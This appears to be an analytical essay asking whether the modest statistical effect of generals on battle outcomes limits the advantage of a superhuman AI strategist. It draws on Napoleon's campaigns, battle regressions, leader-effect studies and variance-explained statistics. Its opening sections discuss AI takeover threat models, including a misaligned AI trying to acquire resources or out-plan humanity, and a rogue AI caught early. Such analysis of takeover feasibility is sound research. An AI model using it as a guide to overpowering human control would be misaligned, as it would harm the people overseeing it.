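# What the record of wars implies about the advantage of a superhuman AI strategist

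## The question and the two readings of the evidence

Napoleon Bonaparte fought more than 80 battles, lost eleven of them, and ended his career in exile. The contrast between his success in battle and his final defeat is sharpest in the 1814 campaign, after which he lost his throne. In February, with about 30,000 men, he attacked a Prussian and Russian army of 50,000 to 56,000 that was marching on Paris with its corps spread out along the roads. He attacked the corps one after another, won four battles in five days, and inflicted 17,750 casualties while suffering 3,400. Five days after the last of these battles, the beaten army had received reinforcements and was advancing again. The coalition against him had brought between 370,000 and 405,000 soldiers to the campaign, while he had fewer than 80,000 for the whole north-eastern front. Paris surrendered on 31 March, and he abdicated in the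 first week of April.

Historians disagree about what such a record proves. Adam Zamoyski, a biographer of Napoleon, finds it hard to credit genius to a man who destroyed the enterprise he had worked so hard to build. The military historian Nolan (2019) argues more broadly in *Do Generals Matter?* that superior generals win battles and campaigns but do not deliver victory in major wars. Statistical studies of battles similarly suggest that differences between commanders explain some of the variation in who wins, perhaps a modest share.

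If the best human commanders change the outcomes of wars only somewhat, how much could a better mind change them? Some people conclude from the record of wars that an AI far better at strategy than any human would gain little from its skill. Others reply that commanders seem to matter little only because they are so alike, and that the record therefore sets no limit on how much a mind unlike theirs could change outcomes.

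### Why the answer matters for AI risk

People who warn that an AI system could take over the world often assume that superior intelligence overcomes inferior resources. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found one such chain six times among four speakers. In this chain, AI surpasses human intelligence, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and humans therefore cannot control, negotiate with or contest it. No step mentions either side's soldiers, factories or power stations. A more common chain, found fourteen times among twelve speakers, includes resources as something that a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with human welfare) tries to acquire.

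Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to a general audience, has compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence to a chess amateur playing a grandmaster. In his comparison, the details of the game hardly matter because the amateur will lose. The pseudonymous blogger titotal objects in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur can beat a grandmaster who starts with enough pieces missing. On this view, a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any intelligence, and humanity might have that advantage if it caught a rogue AI early, while the system still depended on people for electricity and servers.

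Governments face a version of the same question. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some writers expect that the first state or group to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be able to take over the world. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the case for racing to superintelligence assumes that it would give a state a decisive military advantage over every state without it, which against a nuclear power would require undermining that power's ability to retaliate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how intelligent a system would have to be to confer such an advantage as an open question. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that even if a superintelligence worked out how to build a comprehensive missile defence, the speed of construction may still depend on the industry a nation already has.

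A finding that much better strategy brings little advantage would weaken both the warning that an AI could out-plan humanity from a position of weakness and the advice that a state must get such an AI before its rivals do. It would not bear on other dangers of AI.

### Terms

*Generalship* here means the quality of a commander's decisions about where, when and how to fight with the forces given. Soldiers often use the word more broadly. In *Napoleon as a General*, Riley uses it to cover commanding a fighting formation, planning campaigns and directing the military side of national policy, and counts leadership and control among the functions of command alongside decision-making. The narrow sense is useful because it isolates what better thinking would improve most directly.

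A general's skill is also hard to measure. Ares & Athena's *Coup d'oeil or coup d'AI?* points out that generals are judged by results in war. A scholar who rates generals by their victories cannot then use those ratings to explain the victories.

*Material preponderance* is superiority in troops, weapons, industry and money. A supermarket chain has a similar advantage over a corner shop in a price war, however good the shopkeeper is. War on the Rocks' *From Deception to Attrition* describes troops and weapons as a reservoir that a side draws on to fight. This description doesn't cover how well the side uses them.

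The *force ratio* is one side's strength divided by the other's in a battle. In the fighting of February 1814, Napoleon's ratio was between 0.54 and 0.60 counting both armies in full. It was much better at Champaubert, the first of the four battles, because he caught a single isolated corps. Good generalship can therefore improve the force ratio, and a statistician who takes the ratio as given will attribute that part of the general's contribution to troop numbers.

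Much of the dispute comes from confusing two terms. The *share of variance explained* is the fraction of the differences in outcomes, across the cases studied, that goes with differences in one factor. The *slope* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in that factor. For example, imagine a local road race in which every extra year of training cuts a runner's time by one minute. If everyone in the race has trained for between four and five years, training can separate any two runners by a minute at most, while sleep, shoes and stomach trouble spread the field over twenty minutes. Training then explains well under one per cent of the variance in finishing times, even though the slope is still one minute per year.

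A *superhuman AI strategist* is an AI system that plans and directs conflict better than the best human commanders. A more modest example of the same kind of advantage is a navigation program that chooses better routes than the best taxi driver, but with the same car and in the same traffic.

### The two readings

The *optimist reading* takes its name from its implication for human safety. As an argument it runs:

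1. Generalship explains little of who wins.
2. A superhuman AI strategist is a better general.
3. So a superhuman AI strategist gains little.

Several writers reach a similar conclusion using different arguments. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reject the idea of an AI that conquers by playing "3-dimensional chess", though they say their claims are not proven facts. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) expects that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time.

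The numbered argument is weak because it uses "little" in two senses. In the first line the word describes a share of variance, and in the last it describes a change in outcome. The size of that change depends on the slope and on how far the AI's skill exceeds the human level. The road race shows that a factor can account for a tiny share of the variance and still have a fairly steep slope. For the last line to follow from the first, an optimist must also assume either that the slope is shallow or that no strategist could be very far ahead of the best humans.

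The *pessimist reading* goes straight for this joint:

1. The share of variance that generalship explains depends on how much commanders differ.
2. Human commanders differ little from one another.
3. So one can infer nothing from the share about a mind outside their range.

The road race also illustrates the first premise. If it were open to runners spread evenly from complete beginners to people with fifteen years of training, training would explain more than a third of the variance in times. A year of training would have the same effect on a runner's time as before, but it would explain more of the variance because the field was wider. Statisticians call the narrow-field problem "range restriction."

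The second premise, that generals are much alike, is more open to doubt. It might be true, since armies train their officers in similar ways and a hopeless officer seldom rises to command an army. But Napoleon's enemies acted as though generals differed a great deal. Under the Trachenberg Plan of 1813, the coalition's armies were to retreat from Napoleon himself and attack his subordinates until they had an overwhelming advantage in numbers. If commanders do differ a great deal and generalship still explains little about who wins, the optimist's case is much stronger.

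Even if both premises hold, the pessimist can conclude only that the share sets no limit, not that a superhuman strategist would gain a lot. A large gain would require the slope to stay steep beyond the human range, and slopes often flatten. For example, a runner who finishes a race in forty minutes and gets one minute faster with each year of training cannot keep improving at that rate for forty years.

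### Three things "edge" may mean

Both camps speak of the edge that a better strategist would have, and they do not always mean the same quantity.

A superhuman strategist's advantage may mean a higher chance of winning an even battle. In chess, Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. titotal puts his own rating at about 1100, that of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, and that of the chess program Stockfish 14 at 3549. By the usual formula, he would beat Carlsen once in 24,000 games and Stockfish once in 1.3 million, though he warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large. Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against Stockfish. The program is as far above Carlsen as Carlsen is above an ordinary chess master, so in chess a mind outside the human range already exists.

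War has no comparable rating of skill, and luck makes it hard to judge commanders by their records. If every battle were a coin toss, about one commander in sixteen would still win his first four. Luck can't explain Napoleon's whole career, but the French army deserves part of the credit for his victories, and most of his defeats came late, after that army had declined.

"Edge" may also mean the material disadvantage that skill can overcome. In bigserge's retelling in *Who is the greatest general in history?*, the Duke of Wellington reckoned that having Napoleon on the field was as good as having 40,000 extra soldiers. That is more than half the army Napoleon commanded at Waterloo. The remark is a compliment rather than a measurement, but it expresses skill in the right units, as an amount of material. There is a limit to the disadvantage that skill can overcome. At Arcis-sur-Aube in March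 1814, Napoleon had about 28,000 men on the second day against 80,000, a force ratio of 0.35, and he withdrew.

A strategist with a huge edge in even contests may not be able to overcome a huge material disadvantage. Stockfish would beat titotal in practically every even game, but he won most of his games against it when it started without its queen. So even if an AI would win any fair fight, it might still lose if it started in a server room with the world's armies against it.

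Lastly, people may mean the chance of winning a whole war. A war gives the weaker general options that a single battle does not: he can decline to fight, wait for allies, replace his losses, and accept repeated defeats as long as the enemy loses something irreplaceable each time. The coalition of 1814 did much of this, so Napoleon's four victories in February hardly mattered by April. But a long war also gives a strategist more decisions to get right, including some that no battle record contains, such as whom to make an ally and whether to fight at all. We can't tell from the definition alone whether the extra length favours the better strategist or the side with more resources.

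Each kind of evidence bears on a particular step in the two arguments, and usually on one sense of "edge" more than the others.

| Kind of evidence | Claim it tests | Sense of "edge" |
|---|---|---|
| Battle statistics and studies of leaders | Generalship explains little of who wins | Winning an even battle |
| Statistical theory | The share depends on how much commanders differ, so it is no guide outside their range | None directly |
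| Histories of wars | Generalship explains little, when one counts wars and not battles | Winning a whole war |
| Chess with missing pieces | A player far above the human range gains little | Overcoming a material disadvantage |
| Games with hidden information, and wargames | The same claim, where players bluff, guess and depend on luck | Mostly winning an even contest |
| Analyses of what battle statistics hold fixed, such as technology and alliances | An AI strategist is a better general and nothing more | Winning a whole war |

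The claim that human commanders differ little has no row of its own, because nobody has a scale for measuring generalship. The closest evidence comes from studies of leaders, which estimate how much results vary between leaders in similar circumstances. The optimist's first premise is easier to check. It also makes sense to check it first, because the optimist reading would fail if generalship turned out to explain most of who wins.

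## What studies of battles and leaders have measured

The ideal experiment on generalship would give the same army to a dozen commanders, have each of them fight the same battle a hundred times, and compare their records. But each real battle happens only once, and the winner often had the better army. Some researchers therefore compare hundreds of battles and adjust for the size of the armies, while others follow one organisation as its leaders change.

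### Regressions on battles

Rotte and Schmidt (2003), in *On the production of victory*, compared battles fought between 1600 and 1973. They treated an army much as an economist treats a factory, with numbers, technology, leadership, morale and surprise as inputs and victory as the output. A regression (a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay fixed) can then estimate what each input contributes. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout the period, and that leadership, morale and surprise still mattered despite advances in weapons. Recent writing on the subject had stressed technology instead.

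This is evidence that generals are not interchangeable, but the differences between them may still explain only a small share of the variance in outcomes.

Another problem with the leadership variable is that historians scored the generals after the battles, knowing who had won. It is hard not to mark down a general who marched into a trap. Suppose that 1,000 battles are coin tosses in which leadership has no effect. A historian judges which side had the better leader in each, and his knowledge of the results leads him to pick the winner 700 times. The correlation between leadership and victory is then 0.4, and leadership appears to explain 16 per cent of the variance, although the historian's bias produced the whole correlation.

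Hindsight makes leadership look more important than it was, but controlling for other variables can make it look less important. A general achieves surprise by choosing where and when to attack, but a regression with a separate variable for surprise counts the effect of that choice under surprise, not leadership. Similarly, taking the force ratio as given leaves out any manoeuvring by the general that improved it. The results cannot show which of these errors is larger.

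### How well numbers predict victory

Even if generalship explains only a small share of who wins, the record of troop numbers gives little support to the idea that material explains most of the rest.

*The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Fain, 1977) examined 60 engagements from the Italian campaigns of 1943 and 1944. The data came from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO), an American group that turned the records of past battles into numbers. In most of the engagements, attackers had between 1.5 and 4 times as many troops as defenders. But attackers won only 34, while defenders won 23 and three had no clear winner. Fain concluded that force ratios were not good predictors of success, either in Italy or in an older collection of battles from 1618 to 1905. She warned that the two collections may have judged success by different standards. HERO's standard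 was partly subjective, since it combined casualties and ground gained with an estimate of how much of his objective the commander had achieved.

Numbers did no better at predicting casualties. The Lanchester equations, which many military models use, make a side's losses depend on the size of the force it faces. In the Italian engagements, the correlation between the force ratio and the ratio of casualties was only 0.26, which explains about 7 per cent of the variance. Contrary to the equations, the larger a side's advantage in numbers, the more men it tended to lose relative to its enemy. Fain then replaced raw numbers with HERO's estimates of combat power, which accounted for terrain, weather, defensive positions and, where the record allowed, training, morale and leadership. The correlation was then in the direction the equations predict, but it was still only 0.30, explaining 9 per cent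 of the variance.

A share of 7 per cent does not prove that a factor is unimportant, because the same reasoning would imply that troop numbers hardly matter in war. A more likely explanation for the weak link between numbers and victory is that attackers choose when to fight. A commander who has to storm a fortified ridge waits until he has three men for every defender, while one who faces a thin line in open country attacks with fewer. If commanders bring roughly the numbers they need, the remaining differences do little to predict who will win. Numbers can therefore be decisive and still predict outcomes badly, and the same may be true of generalship.

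Battles between very unequal armies are a separate case. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in Conventional Combat* (2017) quotes a passage in which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz reviewed battles that Frederick the Great and Napoleon fought against much larger armies.

| Battle | Commander | His troops | Enemy troops | Force ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuthen | Frederick | 30,000 | 80,000 | 0.38 | Won |
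| Rossbach | Frederick | 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.50 | Won |
| Dresden | Napoleon | 120,000 | 220,000 | 0.55 | Won |
| Leipzig | Napoleon | 160,000 | 280,000 | 0.57 | Lost |
| Kolin | Frederick | 30,000 | 50,000 | 0.60 | Lost |

Clausewitz concluded that a two-to-one ratio may cancel out the skill of the greatest commanders. His evidence is thin. He relied on five battles, and their results don't fit the conclusion, because Frederick and Napoleon won the three in which they were most outnumbered and lost the two in which they were least outnumbered. He also chose commanders already considered great. But if he was roughly right, the best human generalship was worth about as much as doubling the army, which is much more than a "modest" effect.

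There has been little systematic work on the subject since. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, could think of no data-based analysis of force ratios except his own, which covers division-level battles of the Second World War. He split the fighting at Kharkov and Kursk by whether the Germans or the Soviets were attacking, which makes sense if the ratio an attacker needs depends on whose army is attacking.

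Some material advantages do predict outcomes. *Air superiority and battlefield victory* (2020) covered the decisive battles of conventional wars between 1932 and 2003, and found that air superiority significantly raised a country's chances of winning both the battle and the war. But air superiority also depends on generalship. Israel won control of the air in 1967 because its commanders chose to strike Egypt's airfields before most of the planes could take off.

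### Judging commanders by their careers and records

Researchers can avoid hindsight by measuring something about commanders that was settled before they fought. PoliSciData summarises a study that matched the results of more than 250 American Civil War battles with biographies of hundreds of commanders. Union forces did better under competent commanders, and Confederate forces under loyal ones.

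A commander's earlier career is safer evidence of his competence than a historian's rating made after the battle, provided the researcher actually judges competence from it. However, governments do not assign armies at random. If the Union gave its most competent officers its best troops, those officers would have won more often even if their decisions were no better than anyone else's. The link between competence and victory also appears only on the Union side, which is odd because good decisions should have helped the Confederacy as well. Perhaps Confederate commanders were too similar in competence for its effect to show, or perhaps the measure of competence reflects something else that the Union's better commanders had.

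Another approach uses only the results of battles, not the careers of generals. In *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017), Ethan Arsht used a baseball statistic called "wins above replacement", which estimates how many more games a team wins with a particular player than with an ordinary substitute. He collected 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia. For each battle, a model estimates the chance that an ordinary general would have won with the same troop numbers. If that chance is 60 per cent, a victory adds 0.4 of a win to the general's score and a defeat subtracts 0.6. His final score is the total over all his battles.

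Because the score is a total, it favors generals who fought many battles. A general who wins three battles at even odds scores 1.5, while one who wins forty scores 20. Napoleon ranked first with about 16.7, more than twice the score of Julius Caesar in second place. He fought 43 battles, so his average was 0.39 per battle. A general who won every battle at even odds would average 0.5.

Adjusting for the size of the armies also made very little difference to Napoleon's score. He won 38 of the 43 battles. If the model had ignored army size and given every general an even chance, he would have scored 38 minus 21.5, or 16.5. The ranking therefore mostly reflects his wins and losses, and credits him with the effects of his troops, his marshals and his luck. Most other generals have hardly any record to rank. If each side had one general, the 3,580 battles average barely more than one for each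 of the 6,619 generals.

Lotzin (2013), in *The Emperor on the Battlefield*, took up Wellington's remark that Napoleon was worth 40,000 men and set out to test it on the battles of the period. He used contest success functions, which are formulas from the economics of conflict that turn two sides' resources into their chances of winning. They come in two main kinds, and the choice between them determines what "worth" means. Let F be the number of French troops, E the number of enemy troops, p the chance of a French victory, and b a bonus that applies only when Napoleon is present. In simple versions, the two formulas are:

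- Difference form: ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(F − E) + b
- Ratio form: ln(p/(1 − p)) = m ln(F/E) + b

In the difference form, Napoleon is worth b/k men, whatever the size of his army. In the ratio form, he multiplies the army by e^(b/m). If that multiplier were 1.5, he would be worth 10,000 men to an army of 20,000 and 40,000 men to an army of 80,000. Wellington's remark fits the difference form, and Clausewitz's two-to-one rule fits the ratio form. If skill works as a multiplier, it would help a superhuman AI strategist least when the AI starts with a tiny force, because the multiplied force would still be small.

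Under any of these formulas, the bonus includes more than the effect of Napoleon's decisions. He generally took the main army and the Imperial Guard with him, so the French usually had their best troops in the battles where he was present.

### Separating leaders from luck

Even a long winning record may owe a lot to luck. The same goes for a *leader effect*, which is the part of a unit's results that a statistical model credits to its leader and not to its circumstances. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck*, devised a test that separates the two, and applied it to politicians, chief executives and sports coaches. They didn't study generals, but their test shows how easily a leader effect can appear where there is none. It works as follows:

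1. Calculate the average result under each leader, and see how much of the variance those averages explain.
2. Shuffle the order in which the leaders of each city, firm or team served, keeping the length of each leader's term. A mayor who served eight years still gets eight consecutive years, but usually the wrong ones.
3. Calculate how much of the variance the shuffled leaders explain, and repeat many times.
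4. Conclude that leaders matter only if the real order explains more than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

The results for American mayors show why the shuffling is necessary. Mayors appear to explain 60.8 per cent of the variance in employment growth in their cities, but shuffling the mayors only lowers the figure to 60.6 per cent. Cities differ in their long-run growth, and good and bad years come in runs, so almost any set of labels attached to blocks of years will seem to explain much of the variance.

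| Leaders and outcome | Variance explained, real order | Variance explained, shuffled | Leader effect, Berry and Fowler's scale | Approximate share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 24% | 9% |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | Not significant | – |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | None | – |
| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 21% | 7% |
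| Baseball managers (MLB), wins | 38.3% | 32.8% | 25% | 10% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA), wins | 41.5% | 31.5% | 30% or more | 16% or more |

The last two columns differ because Berry and Fowler use "proportion of variation" in an unusual way. They calibrated their scale on simulated data in which each outcome is random noise plus a leader effect. When the leader effect was one-ninth as large as the noise, they counted it as a tenth of the variation. But variance depends on squares, so such an effect adds only 1/81 as much variance as the noise, or 1.2 per cent of the total. Their figures for autocracies confirm that the scale cannot be a share of variance. On their scale, leaders there account for 23 per cent of the variation in growth, but the leaders' averages explain only 17.6 per cent of the variance, even including the part due to luck. If p is the figure on their scale, the share of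 variance is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which gives the last column.

The pattern across occupations does not depend on the conversion. National leaders affect economic growth, and the evidence is clearer for autocracies and countries that changed regime than for stable democracies. State governors affect tax revenue and property crime but apparently not incomes or employment. Mayors have no detectable effect on any outcome Berry and Fowler examined. Chief executives had a detectable effect on only one of nine measures, the amount of cash their firms held. Coaches affect results in every sport studied.

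Of these leaders, coaches most resemble generals. They decide who plays and when, against an opponent who is trying to outwit them, and the result is clear. But they also train their players, and college coaches recruit them, so the measured effect includes more than decisions during the game. American leagues also try to keep teams evenly matched through player drafts and, in most cases, salary caps. Teams therefore differ less in material than armies do, so coaching should explain a larger share of the variance in results than generalship does.

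A 7 per cent share of the variance is compatible with large differences between individuals. Over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots, Bill Belichick was 18 percentage points more likely to win a given game than an average coach, after adjusting for the opponent and home advantage. That difference would raise an even chance of winning to 68 per cent. Berry and Fowler simulated 10,000 leagues in which coaches made no difference, and only five produced a record as good as his.

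But it takes a long time to identify such a person. Using only the first four seasons of a career, Berry and Fowler could not show that any NFL coach in history was better than average. Four seasons come to roughly fifty or sixty games, and very few generals have fought that many battles. Even with decades of data, their test does not reliably detect small leader effects, such as 5 per cent on their scale, so finding no evidence that mayors matter does not show that they don't.

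If voters or owners choose only good candidates, the leaders will all perform alike and Berry and Fowler's test will find no effect of leaders. As they point out, this would not mean that a random person could do the job equally well. They also found, oddly, that NFL coaches barely differ in how often they tell their teams to pass and how often to run. Similarly, they suggest that the coaches may all follow the same rules of thumb or all be close to the best mix. The choice still matters, because a team that ran on every play would do worse.

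The other caution is that if teams sack coaches after bad seasons, good seasons will cluster under particular coaches even when coaching makes no difference. In the NFL, a season well above average cuts a coach's risk of being replaced by about half. Berry and Fowler also simulated this kind of firing and found that the rate of false positives seldom rose much above the expected 5 per cent. Armies, too, dismiss generals after defeats, so a study of generals would need the same check.

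### What happens when the commander changes

Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, came closer to the ideal experiment by following military units through changes of leader. They traced 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War and identified each company's members and captain week by week. A company had about 100 men at full strength. The average company existed for 150 weeks and had three or four captains.

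In one study, captains were rated by how many of their men deserted in weeks without fighting, after adjusting for the company's size, where its men came from, the date, and the colonel in command. In 19 major battles, desertions over the day of battle and the next two days rose by 2.5 per cent in companies with above-median captains and by 4.3 per cent in companies with below-median captains. A soldier's average chance of deserting on the main day of battle was 3.9 per cent, and a captain one standard deviation better than average cut that chance by 1.6 percentage points.

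This design prevents hindsight from affecting the score, which is based on quiet weeks rather than the battles used to measure outcomes. It also addresses the possibility that good captains got good companies, since a new captain's quality was unrelated to the desertion rate under his predecessor.

The deaths of captains provided a natural experiment, because a company that lost its captain in one battle fought the next under a different one for a reason that had little to do with its own discipline. Ferrara and colleagues estimate that when the new captain was better, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *What makes Effective Leaders* (Dippel and Ferrara, 2023), put the effect at almost 15 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Better captains were more likely to die in battle, apparently because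 they led from the front, so the deaths were not quite random. Losing a good captain also hurt morale in its own right, so a company may have deserted more in its next battle because the men missed their old captain rather than because the new one was worse.

The Union army was no more likely to promote its better captains than its worse ones. This matters for the pessimist's claim that human commanders differ little, which relies partly on armies weeding out incompetent officers as they rise. If the same was true of promotion at every level, there may have been some very poor generals and some very good ones. But keeping a hundred homesick men together takes a different talent from planning a campaign, so an army may be right to ignore that talent when choosing its generals.

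The study by Ferrara and colleagues is best known for its comparison of captains with generals. Van Dam (2026) wrote in the Washington Post article *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that's a problem* that a captain was more than three times as influential as any general in keeping soldiers from deserting. He inferred that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than one with a brilliant general and poor captains. The study's data support the ranking, since knowing a company's captain explains more of the variation in desertions than knowing its colonel or its general.

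The effect of captains on desertion doesn't show how much a better strategist could achieve, because preventing desertion is not strategy. Captains at Gettysburg strongly influenced whether their men stayed in line, but they had no influence over whether the army fought there. Dippel and Ferrara note that their measure does not cover strategic or military thinking. The captains who did best on it were brave and trusted by their soldiers, and an AI would not automatically gain either quality by being a better strategist, even if it directed every company.

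The comparison also favours captains. A captain's average covers one company for about ten months, so it includes the effects of anything else that happened to the company in that time, such as an outbreak of typhoid or a missed payday. A general's average covers a great many companies, which evens out such effects. The shuffled mayors show how much short blocks of time can seem to explain even when leaders make no difference. Ferrara and colleagues used a measure of fit that partly corrects for the number of leaders, but the shuffled mayors still explained 52.5 per cent by that measure. Shuffling the captains and generals in the same way would show how much of the gap between them is real.

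One change of commander at a higher level took place in the British 51st Highland Division, which had fought well in North Africa and Sicily. In August 1943 Major General Charles Bullen-Smith replaced Major General Douglas Wimberley, and the following summer the division performed so badly in Normandy that Montgomery judged it unfit for battle and dismissed Bullen-Smith. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Command and Combat Effectiveness*, the war scholar Anthony King considers several causes but concludes that Bullen-Smith's shortcomings were the critical one. In King's account, a commander has to set achievable missions, coordinate the units that carry them out and motivate the troops, and Bullen-Smith failed at all three.

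A single case can show that a bad commander may ruin a good division, but not how often this happens. The division also faced different terrain and enemies in Normandy, after a long war, and King was explaining a failure he already knew about. Shawn Woodford, who wrote the Institute's article, suggests that command might make a difference only at the extremes, with most commanders falling into a broad middle band of competence. If so, the average effect across all commanders would be small, and it would be a poor guide to the effect of an exceptional one.

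None of these studies gives the percentage of the variance in who wins battles that is due to generalship. Rotte and Schmidt found that leadership matters, but their leadership scores came from people who knew the results. Clausewitz expressed skill in soldiers, Arsht in wins, and Ferrara and colleagues in desertions, and none of these can be converted into such a percentage. The firmest percentages are for presidents and basketball coaches. The "modest share" that both camps argue about is an impression people formed by comparing unlike measures. Nobody has shown that generals resemble coaches, but if they do, a share between 5 and 20 per cent would not be surprising.

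## What a share of variance can and cannot show

Suppose that generalship explains 5 per cent of the variance in the outcomes of battles, at the low end of what the figures for coaches would suggest. As with the road race, the share could be small because skill has little effect on outcomes or because the commanders on record differ little in skill. The percentage alone is therefore not enough to conclude, as an optimist might, that a better general gains little.

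### How to calculate the share

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Treat the outcome of a battle as a number, such as the margin of victory, and write it as slope × skill + everything else. "Everything else" includes troops, weather and luck.
2. Work out how much variance skill contributes. Variance is an average of squared distances, so if each unit of skill moves the outcome twice as far, skill contributes four times the variance. Its contribution is slope² × variance of skill.
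3. Add the variance of everything else to get the variance of outcomes. This works only if everything else is unrelated to skill. It fails if, say, governments give their best generals the best troops.
4. Divide skill's contribution by the total.

The result is:

share = slope² × variance of skill ÷ variance of outcomes

In his lecture notes *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions*, Shalizi (2015) derives the same formula and shows that, with the slope and the noise fixed, the share can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending only on the range of the explanatory variable. He therefore tells his students that they cannot compare shares across data sets. By that standard, the 7 per cent for American football coaches is a poor guide to the figure for generals, and a figure for human generals would be a worse guide to the figure for a machine.

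Shalizi also objects to the word "explained", because the share is the same whichever variable is used to predict the other. A historian who used victories to predict skill would get the same 5 per cent, even though a victory cannot cause the skill a general already had.

Even a strong effect can explain a small share of the variance if the outcome is rare. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites Rosenthal's finding that aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack roughly in half but explained only 0.11 per cent of the variance. The share is so small because most people in such a trial have no heart attack with or without aspirin.

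### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show what a 5 per cent share would imply. Let the outcome of a battle be a margin, which is positive if our side wins. What matters for the margin is the *skill gap*, meaning our commander's skill minus the enemy commander's. Measure both the margin and the gap in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of battles have a gap of less than one standard deviation in either direction.)

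In these units both variances equal 1, so the share is the slope squared. If the share is 5 per cent, the slope is the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. A commander who is one standard deviation ahead can therefore expect a margin 0.22 standard deviations better than an even match.

Everything else has a variance of 0.95 and often outweighs an advantage of one standard deviation. If everything else also follows a bell curve, a commander with that advantage wins about 59 per cent of his battles. One who is three standard deviations ahead wins about 75 per cent, and one who is ten ahead wins about 99 per cent, if the slope stays constant. These are averages over battles in which troops and weapons favour each side equally often.

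Suppose material explains 20 per cent of the variance. Its slope is then the square root of 0.20, or about 0.45, twice the slope for skill, so one standard deviation of material offsets two of skill. Comparing shares of variance makes material look four times as important as skill, but its effect per standard deviation is only twice as large.

The table shows how a commander would do if the slope stayed constant, and how they would do if extra skill stopped helping beyond a lead of three standard deviations.

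| Lead in skill (standard deviations of the gap) | Battles won, constant slope | Material disadvantage offset, constant slope | Battles won, flat after 3 | Material disadvantage offset, flat after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 0.5 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.5 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 99% | 5 | 75% | 1.5 |

The columns for material depend on how unequal armies usually are. If each standard deviation multiplied the ratio of troops by 1.5, starting from equal armies, a commander ten standard deviations ahead in skill could offset odds of about 7.6 to 1. That is far beyond Clausewitz's two-to-one rule. Chess games played with missing pieces give better evidence than battles of how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome.

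### Good generals against good generals

The effect of skill on a battle depends on the gap between the two commanders, which can be small even when commanders in general differ a great deal. If armies meet at random, the variance of the gap is twice the variance of individual skill. If good generals tend to face good generals, that figure is multiplied by one minus the correlation between the opponents' skills. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance of the gap to a fifth and reduces the share of variance explained by skill from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. The share falls even though generals differ as much as before and skill helps them just as much. Someone who watched only tennis finals might similarly decide that tennis was mostly luck, because finalists tend to be closely matched.

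The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin described a related effect, the *paradox of skill*, in a 2013 interview with Knowledge at Wharton. As the people in a field become more skilful, luck plays a larger part in deciding who does best. He credits the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no baseball player since Ted Williams in 1941 had batted above .400 (a hit in four out of ten attempts). Gould answered that players had improved and become more alike. Teams recruited players from all over the world instead of parts of the United States, and trained and coached them better. Because players differed less in skill, luck accounted for more of the difference in their results, although there was no more luck than before.

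The same may have happened in war. If staff colleges turned erratic generals into competent ones, the share of variance due to generalship would have fallen even as generalship improved. Skill would still have mattered, and an army that stopped sending its officers to staff college would have done worse.

### What happens when the range widens

Psychologists who study hiring have long corrected for range restriction, because employers see only how the people they hired perform. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a help page for statistical software, gives the standard correction:

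R = r(S/s) ÷ √(1 − r² + r²(S/s)²)

Here r and R are the correlations in the narrow and wide groups, and S/s is the ratio of the wide group's spread to the narrow group's. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives an example in which applicants' scores are spread twice as widely as those of the people hired. A correlation of 0.30 among the people hired becomes 0.53 among applicants, so the share of variance explained rises from 9 to 28 per cent.

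In the invented example, r is 0.22. If the skill gaps were spread five times as widely, R would be about 0.75 and the share about 57 per cent. Five times the spread means 25 times the variance, so skill's contribution would rise from 0.05 to 1.25. Everything else would still contribute 0.95, so skill would account for 1.25 of a total of 2.20, or about 57 per cent.

However, the formula assumes a constant slope. If the slope flattened outside the human range, the share in the wider group would be lower than 57 per cent, and applying the formula to human battles could not reveal this.

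Even in hiring, where researchers know far more about the people involved, the correction for range restriction has gone wrong. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that psychologists had systematically overcorrected, and that hiring tests predict performance considerably less well than previously thought. Many of the original studies had tested people already in the job, whose scores were probably spread almost as widely as those of applicants. The revised figures also changed the ranking of the tests. Structured interviews may predict performance better than cognitive ability does, according to *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, an article from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists.

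The pessimist could make the same mistake by assuming that human generals occupy a tiny part of the range of possible skill and then correcting the correlation for it. Employers can estimate S/s by testing applicants, but there is no such test for generals, so any value for them is a guess. Even with a sound value, the corrected correlation has a larger standard error than the original, as Brown and colleagues note.

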